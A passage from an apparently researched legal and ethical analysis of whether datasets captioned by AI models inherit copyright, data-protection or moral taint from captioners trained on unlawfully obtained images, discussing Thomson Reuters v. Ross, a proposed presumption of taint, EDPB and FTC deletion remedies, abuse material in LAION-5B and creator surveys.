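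Under US law, copyright owners can generally claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss, only if they registered the work before the infringement began. Few people whose pictures appear in LAION's lists are likely to have done so, so a photographer could know exactly what happened and still find a lawsuit not worth bringing. A photographer might reasonably see that as a reason for a taint rule, though Lemley wouldn't.

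### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The closest litigated case to captioning is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a company trained a model on text that other people had derived from protected text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross was a startup building a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

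Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, though their guide told them not to copy and paste. The finished search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

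In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025), the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had to decide whether the memos copied the headnotes or merely resembled them because both described the same opinions. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the matching memo questions and opinions. The real texts are sealed, so he made up an example in which the headnote defines originality as independent creation with some minimal creativity, and the memo question repeats that definition in nearly the same words. He treated a question that was closer to the headnote than to the opinion as strong evidence of copying.

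He found that Ross had copied 2,243 of the headnotes so plainly that no reasonable jury could disagree, and he left the other 587 for trial. He also rejected Ross's fair use defence. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, he decided the first fair use factor against Ross mainly because Ross had used the headnotes to build a tool that competed with Westlaw. He also found harm to the market for legal AI training data.

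Ross had relied on cases that excuse copying as an intermediate step. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, finds little explanation in the ruling of why those cases didn't help. The closest the court comes to explaining it is observing that Ross's engine found relevant opinions for its users much as Westlaw does with its headnotes.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly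 with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. For the appeal, Ross didn't contest that the memo writers had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did.

The appeal covered only part of the case, so the trial court still has to decide the remaining headnotes and other issues. Ross would normally have 90 days, or until late December 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

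Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The same issue arises for image descriptions, which also tend to be short and factual. Judge Bibas compared a headnote writer to a sculptor, who creates by choosing what to cut away. A photo agency could say the same of an employee who decides which details of a picture to mention. If courts accept that argument, more of the alt text in LAION is protected, and more captions that resemble it could infringe.

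Ross lost even though its search engine never showed anyone a headnote. So a builder whose captions copy protected sentences can't escape liability by pointing out that the image generator trained on them produces only pictures.

But the ruling gives little support to the idea of taint. All the memos came from the same company, whose access to Westlaw was undisputed, yet Bibas said that access alone was not proof. If a connection to Westlaw had been enough, he wouldn't have needed to compare the questions with the headnotes. He ruled against Ross only where the wording matched closely.

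The process also differed from captioning. The memo writers consulted the headnotes as they wrote, while BLIP-2 had only a Flickr photograph and its own weights. KALE's captioners were closer to the memo writers because their prompts included a web page's alt text. Ross also paid for the memos to compete with the company whose text the writers were using. CommonCatalog's builders used an existing captioner, and their captions don't compete with anyone's photographs, although the image generator they trained might.

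### A proposed presumption of taint

Judges can compare texts in this way only if they have both texts. Anirban Mukherjee, a principal at the firm Avyayam Holdings, and Hannah Chang, a marketing professor in Singapore, argue in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) that judges soon won't have both. An ouroboros is a snake that eats its own tail, and here it stands for models that learn from the outputs of earlier models.

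Mukherjee and Chang describe a process they call copyright laundering. A developer trains a first model on copyrighted works, filters its outputs to remove obvious copies and uses the rest to train a second model, which then helps to train a third. Each step dilutes the original material further, until any resemblance looks like coincidence. A novelist who sues over a late model in the chain would have to prove that her book was in the first training set and then trace its influence through every later training set.

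They don't think existing law can deal with it. Few outputs would be similar enough to rule out coincidence, and a looser test would punish real coincidences. Protecting an author's style would break a basic limit of copyright. Laws that make developers summarise their training data would help the novelist get started but leave the tracing to her.

Their solution is a rule that looks at where a model came from instead of what it produces. It has five parts.

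1. *Trigger.* A court must have found that the first model's training infringed copyright and was not fair use. Until then nothing downstream is tainted.
2. *Derivation.* The plaintiff must show that a later model or dataset is "principally derived" from the first model. A later model meets this test if it started from the first model's weights, was distilled from it or was merged with it. It also does if the first model's outputs make up a material part of its training data. Where a model has separable parts, the taint may attach to only some of them.
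3. *Presumption.* The court then presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to produce evidence that it isn't. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and make the developer prove the point on the balance of probabilities, because developers hold the training records.
4. *Rebuttal.* The developer can show a clean lineage, with a verifiable list of every dataset, the licences and a record of which weights each model started from. Alternatively, the developer can show that it has removed the taint, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by making the model unlearn what it inherited. Independent audits would have to confirm this. Filtering the outputs wouldn't be enough.
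5. *Remedies.* If the developer fails, the court chooses a proportionate remedy. It might disable the tainted component, or ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. It might order royalties, damages or a share of the profits. It would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continuing infringement or a taint that nobody can remove.

Mukherjee and Chang expect critics to say that their rule would discourage innovation. They reply that industries find lawful supplies once the law removes cheap illicit ones, as the music industry did with licensed streaming after the courts acted against Napster. They also say that the rule would not limit fair use, because it would not apply to a model whose training was fair use.

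This kind of chain exists in captioning. KALE's small captioner, for example, learned from text that larger models had written. If the larger models had learned to write like a photo agency's staff, the agency would struggle to trace that skill through the smaller model.

But the proposal also makes descent from an infringing model a wrong in itself, though Mukherjee and Chang say they are creating no new right. A presumption usually stands in for a fact that is hard to prove, and the defendant can win by disproving that fact. If the fact here were copying, a developer could win by showing that its captions copy nothing. Neither of the two rebuttals allows this, so a developer could prove that every caption is free of protected expression and still lose because the captions came from an infringing model.

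Their comparison with patent law supports the same conclusion. When a patent covers a manufacturing process, a US statute can make the defendant prove that its product came from some other process. But Congress had separately made it an infringement to import or sell a product made by the patented process, so the shifted burden helps prove conduct that is already unlawful. Copyright law has no rule against selling the non-infringing products of an infringing process. Congress could create one, but that would be a lot to ask of judges.

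### Testing their objections to Lemley

Mukherjee and Chang know Lemley's three factors and consider them unworkable for chains of models.

They say that intent is too hard to establish when automated pipelines pass data from one model to the next. That may be true of a company with hundreds of interacting models, but not of most captioned datasets, where a few named people chose a captioner and published their reasons. A court could ask Gokaslan and colleagues what they knew about BLIP-2, and much of the answer is already in their paper.

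They object that nobody can detect infringement in a late model's output. But Lemley asks whether the original infringement would go undetected, and their own rule applies only after a court has found that infringement. The late model's output infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected work. If the work's influence is so diluted that no comparison could reveal it, there is no infringement in the output to detect.

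That answer has a gap, because a model might produce an infringing passage only occasionally and the copyright owner might never see it. Captions are easier to check, since they are a fixed set of text that anyone with the dataset can search. Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger for a chatbot that writes something new for every user.

Finally, Mukherjee and Chang argue that weighing each contribution would be speculation, because one source has so little identifiable effect on a general-purpose model. In CommonCatalog, however, the contributions are easy to separate, since photographers supplied the images and BLIP-2 supplied the text. Their proposal also requires speculation. If a court awards a share of the profits, someone must still calculate how much of the money came from the infringement, and putting that burden on the defendant, as they propose, doesn't make the calculation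 any less speculative.

### Master recordings and samples

To show that their rule would fit existing law, Mukherjee and Chang compare tainted models to DVDs pressed from an illegal master recording. They are right that a shop selling the discs infringes copyright even if it had nothing to do with the master and the discs show no sign of where they came from. But each disc contains the film, which anyone can play and compare with the original. A caption such as "a brown dog carrying a red ball along a beach" contains none of the photographs from which the captioner learned to recognise a dog. Their comparison with moulds for illegal sculptures has the same problem, because the sculptures are copies too.

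Their other comparison is with sampling, where a musician takes a fragment of someone else's recording. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a sample needs a licence however short it is. Mukherjee and Chang take this to mean that taking the fragment can be enough for liability, whatever the musician does with it afterwards. But they also say the fragment must remain recognisable, so some of the original recording is still in the new track. Another appeals court rejected the *Bridgeport* rule in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), a dispute over a 0.23-second horn hit.

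*Bridgeport* also depends on a special provision for sound recordings, which lets anyone imitate a recording as long as they make the sounds themselves. A band can hire a horn player to reproduce the riff without infringing the recording, though it may still need permission from the composer. A captioner that has learned how people describe harbours and writes a new description of a different harbour is more like the hired horn player than a band that samples the recording.

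These examples do show that repeated copying doesn't make a copy lawful. Under existing law, if a captioner repeats an agency's sentence and three later models copy it from one another, the last copy may infringe just as the first did.

### Applying the proposal to CommonCatalog

No court has ruled on BLIP-2's training, so even under this proposal CommonCatalog is not tainted today. That could change if a court found that Meta had unlawfully trained OPT, BLIP-2's language model. A plaintiff could then argue that BLIP-2 is principally derived from OPT and that CommonCatalog's captions are derived from BLIP-2.

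A ruling against one company doesn't automatically bind another. Mukherjee and Chang say that later plaintiffs could rely on an earlier judgment against the same developer or someone closely connected to it. CommonCatalog's builders were not involved in training OPT or BLIP-2, so fairness would require giving them a chance to argue that the training was lawful. To do so, they would have to defend other companies' decisions using records they have never seen.

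This undermines the main reason for shifting the burden, which is that the defendant can easily get the evidence. A large company that trains its second model on the output of its first can do so, but a dataset builder who downloads someone else's captioner can't. CommonCatalog's builders couldn't even find out what data CLIP was trained on. They do have records showing that BLIP-2 generated the captions, but they have already published that fact.

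Whether the dataset is "principally derived" from BLIP-2 depends on what one measures. BLIP-2 generated all of the synthetic captions but none of the photographs. Measured by size, the captions are a trivial part of the dataset.

But Mukherjee and Chang also count synthetic data as evidence of derivation if it gives a model a core capability. CommonCanvas, the image generator, learned to follow prompts from the captions, so it probably counts as derived from BLIP-2 on that test. The case is less clear for CommonCatalog itself, because someone can use the photographs without the captions. The builders could also argue that BLIP-2 was replaceable, since other captioners could have described the same photographs, but Mukherjee and Chang don't say whether that matters.

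Treating only one component as tainted works well for the dataset, because the captions are separate from the photographs and a court could limit its order to them. It helps little with the generator, because training on image-caption pairs adjusts the main network as a whole, so no removable part holds only what came from the captions. OpenCLIP's text encoder is a separate part, but any taint in it would come from its own training on LAION, not from BLIP-2.

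Recaptioning could fix the dataset. If the builders replaced every BLIP-2 caption with one from another captioner, a plaintiff could no longer show that the text came from BLIP-2. A company could afford the computing time, though a volunteer might not. People who had already downloaded the old version would still have its captions.

Replacing the captions wouldn't fix CommonCanvas, because its released weights were trained on the old ones. Its developers would have to retrain it or prove that it had unlearned them. They would also have to produce the new captions without using BLIP-2's text, because training a captioner on that text or having a language model reword it would preserve the connection to BLIP-2.

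The rule might also encourage builders to move from one captioner to the next as judgments arrived, which would gain the photographers nothing. A ruling against BLIP-2 would not cover Florence-2, although Florence-2 also learned partly from LAION. Builders could apparently escape the presumption by switching to Florence-2, even though LAION would remain in the dataset's lineage. A fully licensed captioner would be safer in the long run, but builders would benefit from that choice under the rule only if courts started ruling against the alternatives.

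*Ross* gives an even odder result. Mukherjee and Chang treat Ross's model as a clear example of a poisonous tree because a court has found that its training infringed. If another developer trained a model on results from Ross's search engine, the new model would be presumptively tainted, even though those results are passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. The developer could have taken the same passages from a court's website without the taint.

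### Destroying the model

Some plaintiffs have asked courts to order the destruction of the models themselves. In 2023 Getty Images asked a Delaware court to do this for every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures without permission. *The New York Times* made a similar request about OpenAI's models later that year, and the publisher Ziff Davis did so in 2025. Mukherjee and Chang see these requests as a sign that plaintiffs already think in terms of taint.

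The US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the moulds, masters and other articles that can be used to reproduce them. A model that can reproduce a memorised work might fit either description, but it is harder to apply the statute to a model that can't reproduce the plaintiff's work, even if its makers copied that work in training. The dispute over whether weights are a copy therefore matters here too. A caption that copies nothing is neither an infringing copy nor a means of making one.

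In his law review article *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Daniel Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion can deter misuse of data, but warns that it can be grossly out of proportion to the wrong. A court could order a company to destroy a model worth billions because of a small amount of unlawful data that contributed almost nothing to it. He would have judges weigh the developer's blame, the hardship to each side and whether a narrower order would work. Mukherjee and Chang's similar proposal keeps destruction for exceptional cases.

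Supporters of deletion can answer that money alone may not deter a rich company, which could treat damages as the price of keeping the model. That is a good reason for courts to have the power to order deletion, but a weaker reason to use it on an open captioner. An order against Salesforce wouldn't remove the copies of BLIP-2 that others have already downloaded, or change the captions already generated with it. Privacy regulators have also ordered companies to delete models, but under different laws.

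### Moving the risk upstream

Lawyers who advise companies on synthetic data mostly keep to the ordinary rule, with some caution. In a series on EU law carried by LexBlog, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes synthetic data as a way to push copyright problems "further up the data input line". Somebody still had to train the first model on real works. In a later part, written before the EU's AI Act was final, the firm adds that a developer who trains only on purely synthetic data may not need the text-and-data-mining exception, because the training set contains no copyrighted works. Rightsholders' opt-outs would then affect only the developer of the first model.

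CommonCatalog gets only part of that benefit, because its photographs are copyrighted and its builders rely on the photographers' licences to use them. The argument does work for the captions, provided they reproduce nothing from the captioner's training data.

Peter Lee (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, makes a similar point about American law and adds that the risk depends on how close the synthetic data is to the real works. He gives the example of a synthetic image made by rotating the aeroplane in a copyrighted photograph by ninety degrees. That image may infringe, and so may a model trained on it. A caption that says "an aeroplane in flight" is much further from the photograph.

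In July 2026 Mayer Brown wrote that courts had not resolved how the risk of inherited infringement applies to synthetic datasets used for training. The Third Circuit's ruling two months later didn't settle the question, because people, not a model, had written Ross's memos and Ross no longer disputed the copying. Until a court rules on captions or other text from an unlawfully trained model, a builder can say that the established principles favour the dataset, but can't cite a decision that applies them to a dataset like it.

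Companies can divide that risk by contract. Mayer Brown suggests that the buyer and seller of an AI business agree in advance who will pay if a third party sues over the training data of the model that produced a synthetic dataset. For a dataset labelled with an open captioner, the seller could truthfully promise that it had checked the published information and received no complaints. A promise that every upstream work was lawfully acquired would be much riskier, because the seller usually has no way to check.

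## Checking personal data and images of people used without consent

The people in a photograph usually own no copyright in it, but in Europe they have rights under data protection law, which is clearer than copyright law about inheritance. If a developer unlawfully trained a captioner on pictures of people, this can affect later users while the captioner still contains personal data about those people, but generally not once it contains none.

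The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A photograph of a recognisable face counts, even if it is on a public web page. Whoever decides why and how to use such information is a controller and needs one of the legal bases listed in the GDPR. Developers who scrape the web can't realistically ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, they must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. The GDPR applies to organisations based in the EU and to some outside it, such as those that offer services to people there.

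### Three scenarios from the European regulators

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, what happens to a model if its developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three scenarios in response. Regulators should take the utmost account of the opinion, but they still decide each case on its facts.

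Suppose a company scraped photographs of people without a valid legal basis, trained a captioner that still contains their personal data, and now uses it to label a dataset. A regulator can order the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, and the company then can't keep using that data in the model. Without such an order, the regulator has to consider whether training and captioning had separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of the captioning. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the captioning, the unlawful training may count against it, for instance because the people pictured would not expect this further use.

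Most dataset builders are in the second scenario, in which the captioner still contains personal data but someone other than its developer runs it. The builder is responsible for its own processing, so it can't ignore how the model was trained. The EDPB expects the builder to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't use personal data unlawfully. The check covers the source of the data, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. It should be more thorough when using the model poses greater risks to the people in its training data.

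Much of this check is easy for BLIP-2. Its makers name their image datasets, LAION collected the image addresses from public web pages rather than from a breach, and no European regulator appears to have ruled on the training. A builder should record these findings with the date and check again before each new release, because a later ruling would change the answer. For Gemini or Qwen3-VL, whose training data isn't public, the builder can look for rulings but otherwise has to rely on what the provider says. The EDPB gives such statements limited weight. Even the formal declaration that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which covers compliance with data protection law, may not be conclusive.

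The builder also needs its own legal basis. If it relies on legitimate interest, a regulator would weigh the unlawful training against how the builder uses the model. Running BLIP-2 once over Flickr photographs to get captions such as "a man riding a bicycle" creates very little risk for the people in LAION's pictures, but offering the public a captioner that names strangers creates a great deal of risk for them.

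In the third scenario, the developer trains the captioner unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. If running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its use. Users who later feed in photographs of people need a legal basis to process them, but the training shouldn't affect whether they have one. The regulator can still act against the developer for the training.

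National law can be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that forbids using personal data processed in breach of data protection rules. That is closer to a "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule than anything Lemley found in copyright law. But the provision applies to the data itself, so it would matter for captions only if they contained some of that data.

Regulators can respond to unlawful training with a fine, a temporary limit on processing or an order to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole training dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. The EDPB's examples of these measures don't include erasing captions the model has already written. The list isn't exhaustive, but a dataset builder would have a strong argument for keeping captions that contain nothing about the people in the training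 data.

Training on pictures of people isn't necessarily unlawful. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. But the court was ruling on an urgent application, not after a full trial. Meta had also told its users about the plan and let them object, whereas nobody had notified the people in the pictures that LAION listed.

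The GDPR also has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. The EDPB's opinion doesn't analyse these rules, but it cites a 2023 judgment of the EU Court of Justice on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them. These companies need a specific exemption for the whole collection, even if only one item is sensitive. A web crawl will include photographs from hospital wards, mosques and Pride marches, so this may be the hardest rule for a captioner's developer to satisfy.

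### When a captioner's weights are anonymous

According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the weights, or get it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

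The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. BLIP-2's Q-Former has only about six bytes of weights for each training image, which is useful evidence, and the EDPB suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to parameters. But the model would still fail the test if it had learned one private person's name and face from a picture that appeared on thousands of pages.

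Anyone who has BLIP-2's weights can run OPT, its language model, without a picture and prompt it to continue a sentence about a named person. Researchers have extracted names, email addresses and phone numbers from another language model with text prompts alone. A builder who tests BLIP-2 only with photographs could therefore miss personal data that OPT learned from text.

The EDPB's list of attacks to test for includes membership inference, which estimates whether a model was trained on a particular item. Wu and colleagues' image-corruption method does this for photographs. The attacker must already have the photograph and learns only whether it was in the training data. That reveals little about a photograph from LAION's lists, but if a captioner was fine-tuned on pictures from a skin clinic, it could reveal that the person in the photograph was a patient there.

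The EDPB says a model can't be considered anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data about people in the training data, such as a voice model that imitates a particular person. A captioner trained to recognise politicians and actors by their faces is such a model, since public figures have data protection rights too.

Open weights make a model's anonymity harder to prove. A regulator may accept less demanding tests for a model that only a company's employees can use, while anyone can attack a public model with methods its developer never anticipated. Either way, the EDPB says merely asserting anonymity isn't enough. Similarly, July 2025 guidance from the French regulator, the CNIL, advises developers to document their analysis and, where necessary, test their models with attacks.

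Few builders who download a captioner could prove it is anonymous, so they should assume they are in the second scenario and carry out the check it requires.

### Whether the captions contain personal data

The caption "a man in a green jacket riding a bicycle" doesn't relate to anyone identifiable when it is just a line in a text file, but when it is paired with a Flickr photograph, it describes a particular man. If someone could recognise him in the picture, the caption is personal data about him too.

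That data comes from the licensed photograph, not from the people in the captioner's training data. Replacing BLIP-2 with a captioner trained entirely on licensed pictures wouldn't change the man's position, because the dataset would still contain the photograph of him and a description of his jacket. The builder needs a legal basis for both, and the photographer's Creative Commons licence doesn't provide one.

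In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to people but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to do so. On that reasoning, a company that receives only the captions, without photographs, Flickr identifiers or names, may hold no personal data, although the dataset's builder does. Users of CommonCatalog get the photographs with the captions, so this reasoning doesn't help them.

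A caption that names a real person is personal data even without the picture. If the captioner supplied the name from its weights, information about someone in the training data has passed into the new dataset. The name may be wrong, because a captioner can label a stranger with the name of someone it was trained on. Wrong information about an identifiable person is still personal data, and the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate. Builders already need to search the captions for names of characters and artists, and that search should also cover private individuals.

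Captions can also contain guesses about people, such as "a pregnant woman" or "a Muslim family at prayer". These may come under the stricter rules for sensitive data even if they are wrong. Newer captioners can follow an instruction to describe clothing and actions but not health, religion or ethnicity. BLIP-2 wasn't built to follow such detailed instructions, so someone needs to search its captions for such guesses afterwards.

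People can ask a controller to erase their data, subject to conditions. The builder should keep each photograph's identifier with every caption made from it, whichever model generated the caption, in order to delete the photograph and all its captions if a request succeeds. In a dataset such as MONET, which has up to five captions per image, deleting only the picture could leave several descriptions of the person in place.

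The EDPB doesn't discuss someone who receives captions but never runs the captioner. Its reasoning in the third scenario suggests that if the captions contain nothing about the people in the captioner's training data, using them doesn't process those people's data, so the unlawful training shouldn't affect that use. A court could disagree, but it would have to explain why data protection law applies to a use that involves no data about those people.

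### US orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models they built with wrongly obtained data.

The best-known case is that of Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to delete the photographs and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them indefinitely. It had also used pictures from the app to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the FTC finalised a settlement in which Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

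The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete photographs and videos from deactivated accounts within 30 days. Within 90 days, the company also had to delete the face embeddings of users who hadn't expressly consented to them, and all "Affected Work Product". A face embedding is normally a list of numbers that a program computes from a face. The order defines affected work product as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from Ever's users. A model could therefore have to be deleted even if only one user's photographs were used to develop it.

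The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought this was the first time the FTC had required a company to delete such work product, and asked whether the order destroyed intellectual property rights or only one implementation of them. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* identifies an earlier example, the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data.

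If Everalbum had used one of those models to caption licensed photographs of other people, the definition of affected work product would not seem to cover the captions, because a file of captions is neither a model nor an algorithm. The order is more likely to cover captions of the users' own photographs. It defines a face embedding as data "derived in whole or in part from an image of an individual's face", and mentions numbers only as an example. Read literally, that could include the caption "a woman with short grey hair and glasses".

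An image generator trained on the captions would be at greater risk, because it is a model. The FTC could argue that Everalbum developed it partly with users' photographs, even though they influenced it only through the captioner. Everalbum could reply that it used only the captions. It is unclear from the order whether such indirect use counts. The order applies to Everalbum, its successors, and people who act in concert with it and know of the order, so it wouldn't cover a stranger who downloaded the captions.

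A later order comes closer to covering captions. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required the company to delete the photographs and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Captions are data, so if a captioning model had been trained on those photographs, the FTC could argue that the model's captions were derived in part from them.

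Rite Aid could answer that a caption of someone else's photograph derives from that photograph and is too remotely connected to the shoppers' pictures. The phrase "in part" makes this harder to argue. But if every trace of influence counted, the order would cover almost anything the captioner wrote, including "a dog on a beach", which probably no one intended. Rite Aid also had to identify the companies that had received the photographs or anything derived from them, tell them to delete it all, and demand written confirmation. If the FTC used the same wording against a captioner's developer, and captions did count, a dataset builder could be told to delete the captions it had received.

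The FTC's orders against data brokers used different wording, requiring them to delete historic location data and "any data products developed using this data", according to the law firm Hunton. A captioned dataset could well count as a data product. In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order requiring General Motors to tell third parties to delete driver data they had already received. General Motors can't send those recipients new data until they confirm the deletion, according to Parker Poe (2026), another law firm.

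These orders are settlements, so they don't establish how a court would rule on captions. The scope of each order depends heavily on a few words. If a captioning model's developer becomes subject to such an order, anyone who built a dataset with that model should check the deletion clause for "data", "data products" or "output" before assuming that it covers only models.

### The OkCupid photographs

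In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai used them to train facial recognition models. The FTC alleged that sharing the photographs broke OkCupid's privacy promises and that OkCupid put no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use them.

OkCupid and its affiliate Match settled in March 2026, agreeing not to misrepresent their privacy practices but paying nothing. The settlement didn't require anyone to delete photographs or models. Even so, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It then told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also destroyed any models it had trained with the photographs and had never passed the photographs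 on.

Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, and it didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. In the statements Reuters reported, Clarifai didn't address labels the models had produced. If Clarifai had used one of the models to label a public dataset, deleting the model would have left those labels in every downloaded copy.

The case may also mark a change in policy. On the day the FTC released the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deletion as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't require deletion either. Deletion requirements were common under the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan.

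The FTC's older orders may not be permanent. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to direct a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and final orders, over concern that they might burden AI innovation. For now, an American builder is less likely to face an FTC demand to delete a model than in 2023. That could change while a dataset is still in use, so the builder should still record which captioner wrote which captions.

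### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse images. He used LAION's safety scores to select suspicious links, then had the images compared with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had gone dead and this method could detect only previously identified images.

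Anyone who had downloaded the listed pictures to train a model could have had illegal images on their disks. Thiel advised them to delete their copies or have them cleaned, and recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. An image generator can combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children, so it is hard to tell how much the abuse images contributed to what it produces. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, and that repeated copies of one picture could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

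LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its links with lists from child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford study had confirmed, and kept about 5.5 billion pairs. Removing a link has no effect on a model already trained on the image. The company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face around the same time, but people had already copied it widely.

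Some captioners did learn from the affected dataset. CogVLM, which described the first 100 million images in KALE, is one of them. Its developers list LAION-2B, a part of LAION-5B, among its training data. They filtered out unsafe images first, which may have removed the abuse material, but outsiders can't confirm that. BLIP-2 learned from 115 million images in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset. The Stanford figures are for LAION-5B, so they don't show whether those images included abuse material. Florence-2 learned from a filtered part of LAION, and there is no public evidence on whether any abuse material remained in it.

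CommonCanvas has a more direct link to the affected dataset through OpenCLIP, its text encoder, which learned from LAION-2B, than through BLIP-2's captions.

A captioner outputs only text, so it can't reproduce an abuse image, and an ordinary description of a Flickr photograph contains nothing from one. The dataset's own pictures are a more serious danger, and changing the captioner doesn't make them safe. CommonCatalog contains photographs uploaded by Flickr users, and Aubin and colleagues took images for MONET from LAION's lists. Anyone who works from LAION's lists should start with the cleaned version, and every builder should run the images through a fingerprint-matching service before anyone views them or a model captions them. If the service flags a picture, staff shouldn't open or copy it to check. They should follow the reporting procedure of the responsible hotline, such as the National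 Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and remove the picture and its captions from every version they still distribute.

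## Weighing the moral arguments about consent and benefit

Photographers whose pictures trained a captioning model would have little legal claim against the builder of a dataset it captioned if the captions copy nobody's wording, break no contract and reveal nothing about the people in the model's training data. Many of them would still object that nobody asked their permission. The moral question is whether that gives them a fair complaint against the builder as well as against the model's makers.

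### What creators say

Opinion surveys can't settle that question, but they can test the consent argument's factual claim that many creators would have refused, or set conditions, if asked.

In a survey by the Association of Photographers, 85.3% of members wanted AI developers to get permission in advance rather than make photographers opt out, and 98.4% wanted compensation for past infringements, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a survey of 13,574 writers, who were not necessarily against training on their work if developers asked, paid and gave credit.

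People who like AI often still object to training it on artists' work without consent. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes 41% of creatives as a "pragmatic middle". In that group, 86% said AI had been positive for their work, but 92% said it shouldn't learn from artists' work without consent. Adobe advertises its own image generator as trained on licensed material, so it has a commercial interest in the second result.

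None of these results concerns indirect use, such as a captioner's descriptions of other people's pictures. The nearest evidence is a survey of 378 professional artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), which found that 99% disliked generative AI. One artist had experimented with Midjourney and a similar tool, but stopped on learning that the developers had used art without permission. That artist objected to how the developers made the tools, not to the pictures the tools produced. The survey may have attracted people with strong views, because the researchers recruited mostly through artists' online networks and presented it as a study of effects on the workplace.

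A creator's view of a captioner probably depends on why they object to training. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) shows how common the economic worry is. An illustrator who mainly fears losing work has less reason to object to a captioner than to an image generator, unless someone uses the captions to train an image generator. One who mainly minds not being asked has the same reason to object to both.

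### The comparison with human learning

If training a captioner wronged nobody, there is no wrong for a dataset to inherit. The usual argument for that view goes like this:

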